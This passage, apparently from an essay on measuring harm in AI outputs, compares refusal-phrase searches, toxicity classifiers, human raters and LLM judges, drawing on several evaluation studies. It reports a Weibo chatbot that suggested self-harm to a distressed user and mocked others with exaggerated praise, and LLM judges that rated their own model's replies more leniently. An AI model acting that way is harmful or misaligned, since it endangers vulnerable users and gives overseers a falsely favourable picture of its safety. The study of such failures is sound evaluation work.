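The evaluators disagree partly because they check for different things. Wan and colleagues distinguish instruction compliance (whether the model followed the request) from harmful consequence (whether the output could hurt someone).

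A model can comply with a harmful request without producing harmful output, or refuse and still reveal something harmful. In one example, a model asked for fake news invents a silly headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds that the story isn't true. It has more or less complied, but the story is unlikely to mislead anyone. In another, a model agrees to explain how to make a bomb but gives a recipe for a sauce. A search for refusal phrases would count both responses as harmful, provided neither contains a listed phrase. Conversely, a model might decline to write a threatening letter but mention where the intended victim lives.

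The human rater chose between the two tests according to how serious the request was. For weapons, hacking and serious violence, a reply counted as harmful if the model agreed and offered steps, even if they wouldn't fully work. For fake news, insults and defamation, the content had to be something that could plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. This is a sensible compromise, but it means that the percentage of "harmful" replies includes some counted because of what they might do to somebody and others counted because the model was willing to help.

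If harm lies in consequences, a compliance score is at best a rough forecast of it. Even the human rater could only estimate consequences, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge how much those estimates depended on the rater's knowledge. A programmer can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. The labels also come from one person, so the kappa of 0.81 shows which program came closest to that person's judgement under that criterion, and a different program could have come closest to another rater's.

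The researchers also tried a classifier that detects toxic language but left it out of the comparison. It flagged three of the 1,040 replies, none of them among the 48 that the human labelled harmful. Most of the successful replies gave harmful instructions without toxic wording, so the classifier was bound to miss them.

### A chatbot that upset people politely

Programs that look for rude language can also miss hurt feelings. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, studied Comment Robert, a chatbot that leaves uninvited comments on posts on the Chinese social media platform Weibo. Some users found it funny or comforting. Others shared screenshots of its comments to them in the Robert Victims Alliance, a community with more than 390,000 members.

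The researchers collected about 3,900 usable examples from 2024, many of which included the user's original post, the chatbot's comment and the user's reaction. They scored the comments with Perspective API, and the average scores for toxicity and insult were low. They then read a sample of cases in which users expressed discomfort, anger or distress, focusing on comments with low toxicity scores.

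When one user complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades, an early version of the chatbot cheerfully suggested another way to self-harm. In other cases, it kept responding to ordinary posts with exaggerated praise or irony, and users felt mocked. Chen and colleagues call this "covert toxicity" because humour, slang or casual phrasing hides the hostility.

This study comes closer than most to comparing verdicts with recipients' own reactions, but it can't show how often the program was wrong. Users chose which exchanges to submit, and people probably share the strangest or most upsetting ones. The researchers looked for distress among low-scoring comments, but they don't report how many cases they found or how often users were happy with low-scoring comments. A low average can also include a few comments with high scores.

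Still, one clear case is enough to show that a low toxicity score doesn't guarantee that a comment is harmless. The comment about self-harm would be alarming on any of the views of harm, whether or not it upset the user. Human raters would probably have caught it if they had seen the user's post. Exaggerated praise is harder to catch, because a rater who sees one compliment may be unable to tell that it is the fifth that week, or that the user takes it as mockery.

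Training a chatbot to get low toxicity scores could make this problem worse. It would discourage swearing and open insults but might leave sarcasm untouched. The scores would then improve faster than users' experience did.

### When both answers are reasonable

Human labels can mislead evaluators even when every rater is careful and sincere. A rater might think the driving-test remark could reasonably count as harmful or harmless, depending on whether "harmful" covers insults. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from the disagreement between Ana and Ben because a single person accepts both answers.

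Most rating forms allow only one answer, so people have to choose one even when a reply can be read either way, and a program may choose differently. This can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge. In an invented example, human raters consider 20 of 100 replies clearly harmful, 50 clearly harmless, and 30 open to either reading. When the form forces a choice, they give those 30 the benefit of the doubt and answer "harmless".

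Judge A's assessments match theirs exactly, including on the 30 open cases, but when forced to choose it answers "harmful" for those. Judge B treats the 30 as clearly harmless and also misses 5 of the 20 clearly harmful replies. A company wants to block every reply that could reasonably count as harmful:

| | Humans | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies called harmful when forced to choose | 20 | 50 | 15 |
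| Agreement with humans' forced choices | | 70% | 95% |
| Replies for which "harmful" is a reasonable answer | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Agreement with humans on which replies to block | | 100% | 65% |

Judge B scores 95 percent on the standard check, and Judge A scores 70. But Judge B would let through 35 of the 50 replies that the company wants to block, while Judge A would let through none. The company can't learn this from the forced answers, because a human who answers "harmless" might mean "certainly harmless" or "could be either".

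Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The usual method, which selects a judge by its agreement with forced answers, selected judges up to 31 percent worse than their method, which uses every answer a rater considers reasonable. In the toxicity task, their method ranked Mistral Small first, while the usual method ranked it second worst and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

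That reversal depends on an assumption about how many of the people who labelled a comment "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", because each person had given only one answer. If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, but Mistral Small overtook it when the figure was 30 percent or more. The researchers consider that plausible because the two models that best matched people had figures of 32 and 44 percent. This is fairly weak support, since they also found that judges resolve such cases very differently from one another.

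Even a small figure can change a harm score. Guerdan and colleagues found that, with a cutoff of one half, raising the assumed figure from 0 to 5 percent doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs.

The simplest proposed remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Evaluators can also ask raters to tick every answer they would accept. If evaluators already have a large set of forced answers, they can collect both forced and tick-all answers for a small sample (100 items in the experiments) and use them to estimate which answers raters would have accepted for the rest. The company that uses the judge then decides whether cases with two reasonable answers count as harmful, instead of leaving the decision to each rater's habits.

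A user may have felt thoroughly humiliated by a remark that is open to two readings, so ambiguity in the remark doesn't make the user's experience indeterminate. The proposal gives a better record of what raters think, which improves the check on the program but doesn't bring raters' verdicts closer to users' experiences.

### Comparing a grader with the spread of human ratings

When people disagree, a program can't match all of them, so a fairer test is whether it differs from people by more than they differ from each other. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to an automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four computer science students rated how harmful a model's replies to 120 requests were, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers measured how far the grader's scores were from the students' average, and how far each student's scores were from the average of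 the other three.

If four students gave a reply 1, 2, 2 and 3, for example, the first and last would each be 1.33 points from the average of the other three, and the middle two would be 0 points away. The students would be 0.67 points away on average. A grader that gave the reply a 1 would be 1 point from the students' average of 2, which is further than a typical student.

The actual results depended on the kind of request:

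| Requests | Grader's average error | One student's average distance from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Harmless | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Malicious | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Overall, the grader was about as close as a student, but it did better than a student on the easy requests and clearly worse on the ambiguous ones, where someone could use the answer to help or to harm. Its scores for ambiguous requests were on average 0.71 points too low, so nearly all of its error on them was leniency. The benchmark exists mainly to study such requests, so it may undercount unsafe replies to them by the students' standard. The comparison slightly favours the grader, because an average of four people is steadier than an average of three.

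On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, the grader's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.26 for a student. A grader that is acceptable for judging harm may be noticeably worse at judging quality, so evaluators have to check each separately.

Matching a typical human rater isn't a very demanding standard if human raters often disagree. Weilnhammer and colleagues had language models play users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in conversations with chatbots, and had an LLM judge rate how concerning the chatbots' replies were. Twenty-seven doctors also rated a sample of the exchanges. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.49 with a single doctor's, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

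If the doctors' errors are random and their ratings have a reliability of 0.41, even a perfect measure of their shared view could correlate with one doctor's ratings at no more than √0.41, or 0.64. The judge's correlation with that shared view would be about 0.49 / 0.64 = 0.77, which is good, but a judge would need only 0.64 to do as well as a second doctor. Another program played all the users, so the doctors were rating how safe the replies seemed, and there was no real person whose distress anyone could have measured.

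Programs can also agree and still be wrong. When two judge models from different companies scored whole conversations from Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, their scores correlated at 0.91. This suggests the judges are consistent, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes. The researchers also found that judges rated replies from their own model as less concerning than other judges did. A company that uses its chatbot to judge itself could therefore get a result that is too favourable.

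In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study outside safety, several LLM judges scored analyses of human-rights cases consistently, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average of three human annotators. After correcting for chance, the humans barely agreed with each other on one criterion, which would have lowered the correlations. Yet the judges and the humans all ranked the three methods of producing the analyses in the same order. As with outsiders who rate emotional support, an LLM judge may be able to compare whole systems even if it is a poor guide to individual cases.

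Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that LLM judges can give the same text different scores on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove a bias that is present in every run.

### Whether a judge needs feelings

A program doesn't obviously need to have felt insulted to predict what people will find insulting, just as a cardiologist can recognize a heart attack without having had one. Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive raters, who had to disregard their own feelings, agreed with one another far more than the raters who consulted theirs. Language models have also matched the emotion labels that writers gave their own texts better than human strangers did.

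A person's own reaction can make it harder to judge how others would react. This may have happened when Black raters and all the other raters gave opposite verdicts on one AI-generated image. A program has no reaction of its own to generalize from, and it has learned from a vast number of complaints, diaries and arguments, many of them by people no rating panel would have included.

The case for human judges is that their feelings give them evidence that isn't in the guidelines. A rater who winces at a new kind of insult has some reason to think it hurts, even if nobody has labelled anything like it. A program may recognize the insult if it resembles older ones. But if its only information about feelings comes from labels and text, it can't independently detect a hurt that people haven't expressed. Suppose that users are ashamed to complain about a certain kind of remark, and that raters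 always pass it as banter. The program would learn that such remarks are harmless, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce the error.

This advantage is limited because raters don't have access to the user's feelings either. Their own reaction is good evidence only if they resemble the user in the relevant way, and a veteran moderator may no longer react at all. If "offensive" means that suitable people would feel offended, a program without feelings can't be one of those people, but it can still predict their reactions, as human raters do when they judge on someone else's behalf.

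Neither a classifier nor a language model can tell from a remark alone which users it will humiliate. If 100 users receive the same remark about failing a driving test and 40 of them feel humiliated, a judge that sees only the remark can at best predict that 40 percent of users would be. If it must give one verdict for everyone, it will be wrong about at least 40 people. Having feelings wouldn't help it, but knowing which users had just failed a test might.

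Developers could remove one of the two substitutions by training programs on recipients' own reports instead of strangers' verdicts. They would have to test the programs on new users and keep asking users how replies had affected them. Without new reports, the programs' predictions would become outdated as people invented new insults.
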